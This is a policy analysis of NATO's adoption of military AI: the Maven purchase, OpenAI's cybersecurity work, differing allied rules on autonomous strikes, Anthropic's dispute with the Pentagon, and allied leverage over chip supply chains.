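NATO's purchase of Maven from Palantir took six months from the statement of requirements to the contract. In *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, RUSI's Noah Sylvia called this speed "insane by defence standards", since military software usually takes years to arrive and is often out of date by then. NATO saved time by not holding a competition. An official at SHAPE told Janes, a defence publication, that allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that nine NATO countries were already using Maven.

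This choice made sense because a system that nine members know is easier to connect than a new one. But NATO gave up the bargaining power of a rival bid, and each command that trains on Maven makes it more expensive to switch suppliers later. In August 2025, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), an announcement by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, described staff learning the system so that they could build it into NATO exercises. Vice Admiral Morley later told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and advised care over how data enters and leaves the system.

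NATO's command system could also come to depend on access to American AI models through Maven, because SHAPE plans to add new models to it as they appear. If staff come to rely on an American frontier model inside Maven, an export order against that model could weaken the system even if Palantir's own software kept running.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, recommends keeping backup systems that staff have rehearsed using. These are meant for cases of hostile interference and technical failure, but they would also help if a supplier withdrew. The study also proposes a code of conduct for NATO's dealings with AI companies, partly because a small, exclusive group of suppliers could form.

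### The Ankara declaration

On 8 July 2026, eight days after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, NATO leaders issued *The Ankara Summit Declaration*. AI appears in a single sentence: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." A warfighting cloud is, roughly, shared computing infrastructure that different countries' forces can use to store, exchange and process military data. Interoperable means that the countries' systems can work together, so a German air-defence unit could use data from an American sensor without someone converting it by hand.

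The leaders gave no date, budget or definition for either project. Elsewhere in the text, they specified more than $50 billion in new procurement and €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026. At the same summit, they launched a plan to invest more than $40 billion in defences against drones over five years.

The declaration also leaves out the conditions on which allies would get powerful models. It does not specify who may use them, how much notice a supplier must give before cutting off access, or what happens to a military system that depends on such a model. It does not require testing models for dangerous behaviour before adoption, or address how fast companies should develop more capable ones.

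Some of these omissions matter more than others. Summit declarations have become short, and the principles of responsible use still apply when leaders do not repeat them. The pace of development is largely a civilian matter that NATO would not normally address. The lack of access terms is harder to excuse, because NATO's public AI strategy does not contain them and the June controls had just shown why they matter. The public record does not show whether Washington resisted such terms or nobody proposed them.

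In the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara*, LeAnne Noelani Howard expected agreement on the cloud and the models to be harder to reach than agreement on the summit's industrial programmes, and urged allies to seek progress within months. A shared cloud raises awkward questions, such as where the data will sit, whose courts can demand it and which companies will run the servers. The word "transatlantic" suggests a role for American providers, which will reassure some European governments but not others.

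### OpenAI's work with NATO

In March 2026, OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. Chief executive Sam Altman had first said the contract under consideration was for all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him.

The work OpenAI announced in November has a narrower purpose. NCIA gives NATO's core institutions access to cybersecurity models through the Daybreak programme. OpenAI lists the programme's uses as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming suspected vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. Yeni Şafak reports that the company announced the work during NATO Edge, a technology conference in Izmir, Turkey.

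The most quoted number is NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and the total includes both users' inputs and the models' outputs. "Up to" means 300 billion is a peak, so a typical month may be much lower.

The total also counts tokens again each time an AI rereads them. If an AI agent examines 100,000 tokens of code in 50 steps and rereads all of it at each step, it will use about 5 million input tokens on one investigation. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover about 60,000 investigations. The peak therefore indicates use far beyond a small trial, but it does not show how many flaws NATO found, how many alarms were false or whether its networks became safer.

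Nearly all public information about this work comes from OpenAI, and press reports repeat its token figure. NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, confirmed the cooperation and called such models a "generational leap" in cybersecurity, but his agency is a customer and he gave no results. The checked findings of ENISA, CERT-EU and CERT Polska, all outside NATO, are better evidence. They make it plausible that NATO benefits too, but they do not measure how much, because NATO's networks and staff are different.

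Browne also said, in a statement quoted by Help Net Security, that experience with the models would help NATO "evaluate competing solutions" and decide what to buy. This suggests that NATO has not permanently committed to OpenAI. Comparing OpenAI's models with others on the same code would be a useful next step.

OpenAI also supported the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a NATO-accredited body outside the alliance's command structure. In a new part of the training, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Crossed Swords has traditionally trained the attacking side, so the exercise went somewhat beyond the repair work for which OpenAI promotes Daybreak. No published results show how well the agents performed against a capable opponent.

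Some allies have access to the programme separately from NATO, and Ukraine, which is not a member, uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI chose all these partners under American law. NATO membership was not required and did not guarantee access.

### AUKUS and the Five Eyes

Some allies also work on AI in smaller groups, where it is easier to agree and to protect secrets. One such group is AUKUS, made up of Australia, the UK and the US, whose Pillar II covers advanced military technology, including AI, autonomous systems, cyber and quantum technology. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries had their drones search for targets together, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. This would be difficult in NATO, because several of its 32 members would not want to share their models with all the others.

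Pillar II also changed American law somewhat. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom from licensing, but kept a list of excluded technologies. The exemption applies to military goods and know-how. It did not help British or Australian users in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order covered all foreign nationals.

The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 Anglo-American agreement on signals intelligence, which the two governments kept secret until 2010. The partners have no common budget for AI and no joint authority over companies, but their cyber agencies publish joint advice, such as the April 2024 guidance on running AI systems securely and the summer 2026 warning about AI-driven cyberattacks.

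People take a warning like this seriously because the agencies that issued it see secret evidence of what attackers are doing. But readers outside the agencies cannot check that evidence, and nobody has to act on the warning. The warning also does not give cyber agencies the AI models they might need to follow its advice.

| Format | Members | Secrecy | Decision rule | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
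| NATO | 32 countries in Europe and North America | Summaries public, full strategies internal | Consensus of all members | Standards, shared systems, support for start-ups |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Mostly secret, some trials public | Agreement of three governments | Joint military development |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Intelligence secret, warnings public | Each government decides what to share or sign | Threat intelligence and security advice |

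The smaller formats are better for sharing sensitive technology, but they leave out Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They also give their members no right to American models, as the June order showed.

### Should NATO coordinate frontier AI policy?

Supporters of a larger role for NATO can point to its experience with secrets. It already has cleared staff and protected channels, which it could use to tell allied governments if an American laboratory found that a new model could break into military networks. It also has a precedent for discussing a dangerous technology that a few members control. In the Nuclear Planning Group, every ally except France consults on nuclear policy, while the American president still decides whether to use American weapons. A similar group on AI could hear about new capabilities early and discuss planned restrictions before they took effect.

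Secure channels help only if Washington wants to use them. In June 2026 it gave allies no notice of its order, although it could have reached all of them through NATO within hours. A consultation group would make such silence more embarrassing, but the decision would still be Washington's. Briefing 32 governments also carries a greater risk of leaks than briefing five.

The case based on standards is stronger. A company that wants to sell to many armed forces would rather meet one set of requirements than 32. NATO could ask suppliers for test results on each new version of a model, records of an agent's actions, and a design that lets the customer switch to another model. It already has a review board and test centres for part of this work. One reason for doubt is that the board has been working on a certification standard, a less demanding task, since 2023 and has apparently not finished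 it.

NATO's buying power is harder to assess. European allies and Canada raised their core defence investment by more than $139 billion in 2025, and even a small share of this would make them important customers. But they spend it through national budgets, and the United States accounts for well over half of all allied defence spending. The other allies would have to agree on common terms to buy as a group, and even then their contracts would not override a US order restricting exports.

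NATO's need for consensus is a serious obstacle, above all because that consensus must include the United States. The other 31 members therefore cannot use NATO to put formal pressure on the US government over access to AI models. But any access terms NATO did adopt would have the support of the one government able to withdraw the models, which a purely European agreement would lack.

Allies can also act without consensus when a project does not need every member. Only 24 allies finance the Innovation Fund, and six signed the 2025 letter that started a network of test ranges for new technology. A smaller group could agree on common contract terms in the same way.

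NATO's slow adoption of new technology is a related problem. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. This is fast for military equipment, but Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. Buying access to a hosted service helps, since the supplier can update the model without a new procurement, but testers then have to keep up with the updates.

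Frontier AI also depends on countries outside the alliance. The Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking machines, belongs to NATO, but Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, does not. Neither do Japan and South Korea, which supply materials, equipment and memory. NATO can cooperate with non-members, and Japan and South Korea already take part in the Tallinn cyber centre that organised Crossed Swords. But they have no seat on the North Atlantic Council and are unlikely to let it set policy for their largest industries. Taiwan has no formal relationship with NATO.

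Cold War export controls are a useful comparison. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a separate committee that included most NATO members. CoCom also needed consensus, so working outside NATO did not remove the difficulty of getting every member to agree. But it did allow them to include Japan, a major industrial country that the North Atlantic treaty excluded.

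The most important objection to NATO setting rules for frontier AI is its military remit. A hospital, a bank and a defence ministry may all use the same model, so decisions about its release affect all of them, and NATO has neither the legal powers nor the civilian expertise to weigh their interests. It has also committed itself to adopting AI quickly, so it would be a poor judge of whether companies should slow down. Rules from a military alliance would probably also be harder for China to accept, even where both sides feared the same accident.

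NATO is therefore well placed to coordinate how allied armed forces buy, test and use frontier models, but it should not coordinate frontier AI policy as a whole. It could begin with the access terms missing from the Ankara declaration: a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws a model, a tested replacement for every important use, and the right to examine each major update before it reaches a command system. The hardest part would be getting the United States to agree to the notice period, but allies can arrange the replacements without American agreement.

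## Military AI shared by allies with different national rules

Even if allies adopted common terms for buying and testing AI, each government would still decide when its own forces' weapons may fire, and their rules differ.

### Technical interoperability and authority thresholds

NATO wants its warfighting cloud to have technical interoperability, which means that allied systems can work together. Interoperability does not require allies to agree on authority thresholds, the national rules that set which actions a weapon system may take and what human approval they need. For example, allies can connect one army's radar to another army's missile without agreeing whether the missile may launch before an officer approves the target.

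Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together, but has no rule for which ally's threshold applies when two allies use the same system. NATO's principles of responsible use don't help much, because they require clear human responsibility but don't specify which country's officer is responsible.

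The United States distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. The Pentagon permits both kinds if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that official US guidance describes as flexible.

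Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The United States rejects the term "meaningful human control". Germany's governing parties went further in their 2021 coalition agreement, opposing lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promising to seek an international ban. That coalition left office in 2025, so the agreement is limited evidence of current German policy. The wording may exaggerate the practical differences. An officer who sets tight limits on a weapon before a mission might satisfy both the American and the British standard.

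### A target that appears for eight seconds

Suppose allies A and B share a targeting chain, the sequence of sensors, software and weapons used to find and strike a target. A requires a human to approve each strike, while B lets the system strike on its own within limits a commander has set in advance. An enemy rocket launcher crosses a gap between two woods and is visible for eight seconds (an invented figure).

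1. After one second, software on A's surveillance drone has classified the vehicle as a rocket launcher.
2. After two seconds, the network has sent its position to the nearest weapon, a munition of B's that is already circling overhead.
3. Under B's rule, software checks that the vehicle is in the permitted area, is a permitted type of target and is not near a known civilian site. The munition locks on at second three.
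4. Under A's rule, an officer has to notice the alert, study the image and approve the strike. This takes ten seconds, so approval comes at second twelve, when the launcher has been out of sight for four seconds.

The two allies have all the technical interoperability they need by the end of step 2. Whether step 3 or step 4 comes next is a question of authority that someone has to settle before the launcher appears.

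B's rule is faster but leads to more mistakes. If 95 of every 100 vehicles that the software labels as launchers are launchers, B's munitions will attack about five wrong vehicles in every 100 strikes, and some of these may be civilian. A's officers would catch some of those errors, but they would miss every launcher that is visible for only eight seconds. If launchers usually stayed visible for 20 seconds, A would miss very few of them, so the right threshold depends partly on how long targets stay visible.

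American definitions leave some doubt about whether B's weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. No operator picked out this vehicle, which suggests that the munition is autonomous. But an official could argue that "rocket launchers in this area" is a specific target group, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon and calls for an update to the definitions. Two allies could therefore adopt the same wording and still program their weapons differently.

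### Whose threshold should govern?

Oktenli proposes that a shared system apply the strictest threshold among the states using it. Each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service. The system would record which threshold it had applied, and allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. In the example, A's officer has to approve the strike and the launcher escapes. Accountability is clear because a named person makes each decision, but approval means little if that person has two seconds to look at a blurred image.

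This rule keeps A from taking part in strikes that its own law forbids. But it also gives B a reason to leave A's drones out of the chain, especially if the escaped launcher later fires on B's troops. Allies' thresholds also can't always be ranked from lax to strict. One ally may require human approval but allow many kinds of target, while another allows automatic fire at only a few kinds. A system that combined the strictest parts of every ally's rules might be more restricted than any single ally requires.

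Under an owner's rule, the threshold of the state that owns the weapon applies. B's munition strikes at once, and B answers for the result. This is simple and fast, but A's drone found the target, so if the vehicle turns out to be a civilian truck, A's government will have to explain why it supplied the data for a strike its own officers could not lawfully have made. If the network's software assigns each target to the weapon that can strike soonest, it will tend to favour weapons from the ally with the loosest rules, which would make the problem worse without anyone intending it.

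National caveats are the limits that governments place on their own forces in a coalition. Commanders have dealt with them on paper for decades, and allies could write them into their shared software. One ally's drone might tag its data to bar a strike without human approval. Without that approval, another ally's munition could fire only if one of that ally's own sensors had also detected the target. The system would stay fast wherever no caveat applied, and a log would record which rule stopped or allowed a strike.

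National caveats make a shared system more complex. Engineers can easily encode a forbidden area, but a legal duty to avoid disproportionate harm is harder to encode because it requires judgment. Governments change their caveats, sometimes during an operation, and each change needs testing across the network. An enemy that worked out the caveats could move its launchers through the areas where the fewest allies may fire. Caveats also cause resentment when some countries' forces carry more of the risk than others.

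Oktenli names three parties who might be accountable for a disputed strike: the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. NATO has not decided in advance which of them would be accountable. Oktenli doubts that the ordinary chain of command solves this, because autonomous systems are meant to act faster than a commander can decide. That is true at the moment of the strike, but commanders can still set limits beforehand. Allies could agree that whoever approves those limits is accountable for strikes within them.

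For attacks on ground targets, the best default seems to be the stricter national threshold, applied through software caveats. Defence against incoming missiles needs a separate rule, because the people the system protects could die while it waits for approval.

### How American and European policy diverged

ICDS writes that European governments assumed US policy and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would remain consistent with the principles NATO had agreed. That assumption became much less reliable in 2026.

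The main American text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. It orders defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff without delay. The agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

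The White House memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. But the privacy protections it names are for American citizens. The memorandum calls for interoperability among American agencies and does not mention interoperability with allied forces. It mentions allies only where it instructs the State Department to work with them on threats from foreign AI.

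The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so allies cannot yet plan around the revised US rules.

According to ICDS, the Pentagon's new AI strategy has the same aims as the memorandum. ICDS says the United States increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans want to integrate AI in a safe, transparent and accountable way. This contrast is slightly overstated. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons that emphasise human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). But the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so even the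 more cautious American position favours wide adoption.

American forces are also reorganising around autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. The command is still a proposal, with a target date of October 2027. But an office already coordinates the Pentagon's investments in autonomy, and army guidance is meant to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If this succeeds, allies will meet the threshold problem in ordinary exercises within a few years.

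### The military AI summits and the UN talks

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produce political declarations without legal force. The United States endorsed the documents from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but not the one from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed that document's 20 principles at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight where security allows, which would help allies learn one another's thresholds.

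More countries joined later. The list published with the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) has 45 names, including 24 of NATO's 32 members as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. The eight missing NATO members are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. European allies are therefore split among themselves, and the missing members include Poland and the three Baltic states, which are among the allies most exposed to Russia. Their reasons are not clear. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

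The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, could eventually produce binding law. Before the November 2026 review conference, seven countries proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Belgium was the only NATO member among them, alongside Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

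The compromise gives government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate for a binding treaty. The Red Cross's position has wide support, since 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. But in a forum that works by consensus, one major military power can block an agreement. Allies that want a common threshold before 2028 will have to agree on it among themselves.

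### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies, as well as governments, set limits on military AI. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

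The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed in late February 2026, and in early March it formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A defence official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran at the time, partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Hegseth had allowed six months to move the work to other suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software was an urgent danger.

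The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis to believe it would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

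*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked in October for the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

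The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons their forces use, and commanders need to know that a tool will work during a battle. These reasons support buying from another company, but they do much less to justify a label that also stops other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

### What the dispute means for an ally with the same supplier

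The designation does not bind allied governments, so a European defence ministry can still buy Claude, but it does apply to European companies that work for the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contractors may not use Claude in that work but may use it elsewhere. A British firm that supplies both the American and the British armed forces might have to maintain two versions of its software, or drop Claude from both to save money. If it dropped Claude, the British armed forces would lose the model from that software because of a contract dispute that did not involve Britain.

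NATO is similarly exposed through Maven. It is not publicly known whether NATO's version used Claude. But if Palantir removes a model to satisfy the Pentagon, it may not want to keep supporting that model for a much smaller customer. Before relying on such a system, an ally should find out which models it contains and test how well it works without each of them.

Restrictions like Anthropic's could suit some allies. A government that requires human approval of every strike loses nothing when its supplier forbids fully autonomous weapons. But in a targeting chain shared by allies A and B, the supplier's usage policy adds another threshold to theirs. If the policy forbids B's way of using the system, B will want a different model even if A is content with this one.

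Like the White House, allies want AI that no supplier can disable, but allies' contracts cannot override an American export order. The appeals court's ruling may also affect European companies that sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", which would include a European firm whose usage limits reflect its own country's law. The government disputes that the case has such broad significance.

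### Escalation

A shared system can also draw a cautious ally into a wider conflict. Oktenli calls this escalation through diffusion, in which one member's permissive threshold commits the whole coalition to consequences that other members never authorised. In the example, B's munition might destroy a Russian vehicle on the wrong side of a border, and Moscow would be unlikely to take into account that A required human approval.

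The Atlantic Council foresight study on algorithmic warfare offers some evidence on how such incidents might develop. Its researchers scanned for emerging technologies, interviewed experts, held an off-the-record workshop in Washington and built scenarios. They examined how an enemy could use cyber, physical or electromagnetic attacks against the data, algorithms and computing power behind military AI. They also considered whether an enemy would use a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics over a wide area.

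Workshop participants considered how to respond to a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomatic action and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They regarded a nuclear pulse over NATO territory as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for the alliance.

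The study's main finding is that using AI in a weapon does not by itself change the likelihood of nuclear use, which depends more on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties. AI can still raise the risk indirectly. Faster systems leave people less time to notice an error, bad data can mislead commanders, and enemy interference in a complex system is hard to distinguish from a malfunction. If B's munition hit the wrong vehicle, B might need days to find out whether the software had failed or someone had tampered with the weapon, while the other side was already choosing a response.

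These findings are plausible but rest on limited evidence. Experts in a workshop have no casualties to answer for and no public demanding retaliation, so they may choose more calmly than governments under attack. The researchers also described a less likely scenario in which military AI does lead to nuclear pulse attacks. The case for a human check is stronger where a mistake could cause many deaths or hit another state's territory, and allies could account for this when setting shared thresholds.

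### European forces without American AI

ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, above all the advanced models that would coordinate physical attacks with cyber and electronic operations. This conclusion depends on the premises that future forces will need advanced AI to coordinate operations fast enough, that Europeans cannot count on American models being available in every crisis, and that American systems may not follow the rules Europeans consider binding.

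The export order of June 2026 supports the premise about availability, and the policy changes since then support the premise about rules. It is less certain how much of a modern force needs a frontier model. In the example, the software that recognises a rocket launcher can be a small program running on the drone, and European companies can build such programs. A frontier model would be more useful at headquarters, where staff combine reports from many sources and compare plans. European forces could fight without that help, but probably more slowly than an opponent that had it.

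Opponents of separate systems argue that they would weaken joint operations. European forces rely heavily on American satellites, intelligence and command networks. If European and American forces used different software, they might have to convert data, train staff twice and reconcile two pictures of the same battle. In an eight-second engagement, even a short delay between systems could mean losing the target. A weaker European model might also misidentify more targets, the kind of error that stricter European rules are meant to prevent.

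This objection is strong against replacing American systems, but weaker against being able to operate without them. Two armies can share data formats while using different models, just as two people can exchange email through different companies. An ally could run an American model in normal times and keep a European or open-weight one connected to the same data as a backup. Staff would need to practise with the backup regularly, which would cost money and somewhat lower performance on the days they used the weaker model.

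Allies with separate AI systems would still disagree over thresholds. Whenever a European drone finds a target for an American weapon, they would have to decide whose rule applies. European governments should therefore start with the parts through which they exercise their own authority: the software that applies their thresholds, the caveats attached to their data and the logs that show who approved what. These cost much less to build than a frontier model, and allies need them whether or not the model is American.

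## Allied leverage from chips and chipmaking equipment

Allies that want frontier models must rely on American companies, but those companies cannot make the chips their models run on without parts and machines from allied countries. Some allied governments and researchers therefore ask whether allies could use these supplies as bargaining leverage.

Leverage is the ability to harm the other side in a way it cannot easily avoid. It usually requires a chokepoint, which is a supply step with so few providers that one of them can block everyone downstream, and a government willing to use that chokepoint. A large market share does not guarantee leverage. For example, if Norway stopped selling salmon to the United States, Americans would buy more from Chile.

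### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California but does not make them. In Taiwan, TSMC coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. A Dutch machine from ASML then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, using mirrors that the German company Zeiss has polished to a fraction of a nanometre. TSMC repeats the process for dozens of layers, using Japanese and American machines to add and remove material in between. Finally, it joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korea, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

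The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025, and the delays are rough judgements.

| Supply step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | When a halt would reduce the supply of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | After a year or more, since chipmakers keep their existing machines |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss, Germany | 100% | Later still, once ASML has used up its stock |
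| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Japan | about 90% | After a year or more |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | about 90% | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | about 80% | Within weeks or months |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | about 90% | Within weeks or months |

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan could hurt American AI companies fastest, but also depend most directly on American military protection. The Netherlands and Germany have complete monopolies, but halting their deliveries would take much longer to have an effect.

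The allied part of the chain has its own weakness in that it depends on minerals refined in China. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. An ally in a dispute with Washington over chips would still need Chinese gallium and rare earths.

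### How allied export controls came to follow American ones

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed it not to license a sale. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of many other chipmaking tools to China. American toolmakers then complained that they had lost sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make.

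The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, but did not publish the agreement. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print somewhat coarser circuits than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules.

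In these talks Washington could threaten to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to some goods made abroad with American technology. After it used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC, whose factories contain American machines, stopped making Huawei's chips. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. In 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for some older ASML machines that the Dutch had left uncontrolled, and a year later the Dutch took over the licensing.

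In December 2024 Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. This gave allies a choice between controlling their own exports and having Washington do it for them. Most governments prefer to control exports themselves because they keep the licensing decisions, but they still end up with largely the policy Washington wanted.

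In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Senate version of the MATCH Act, a bill now in Congress. As *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes it, this version would give the administration 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt controls comparable to those of the US. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The restrictions would cover new sales, as well as repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories.

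Maintenance matters because Chinese companies have prepared for a ban on sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and wants to keep deciding on licences case by case. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an interest in saying so, but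 earlier controls did lead China to spend heavily on domestic toolmakers.

In late November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. A spokesperson for one of its lead sponsors told The Epoch Times that she expected it to pass as part of the annual defence bill.

### The diffusion rule

Allies are also subject to American controls as buyers of chips. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries were limited by default to about 50,000 advanced chips each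 through 2027, though data-centre operators that met American security requirements could buy more.

The countries facing limits included 19 NATO members, among them Poland, the Baltic states, Greece, Portugal and Turkey, and 17 of the 27 EU members. The limits conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company could have bought chips for a data centre in Leipzig but might have needed an American licence to install them in Poland.

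The rule also created the first US export control on the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. It might not have covered access to a model running on a US server, which is the kind of access the US government cut off in June 2026.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allied complaints may have contributed to this decision, but so did strong opposition from Nvidia and other American sellers.

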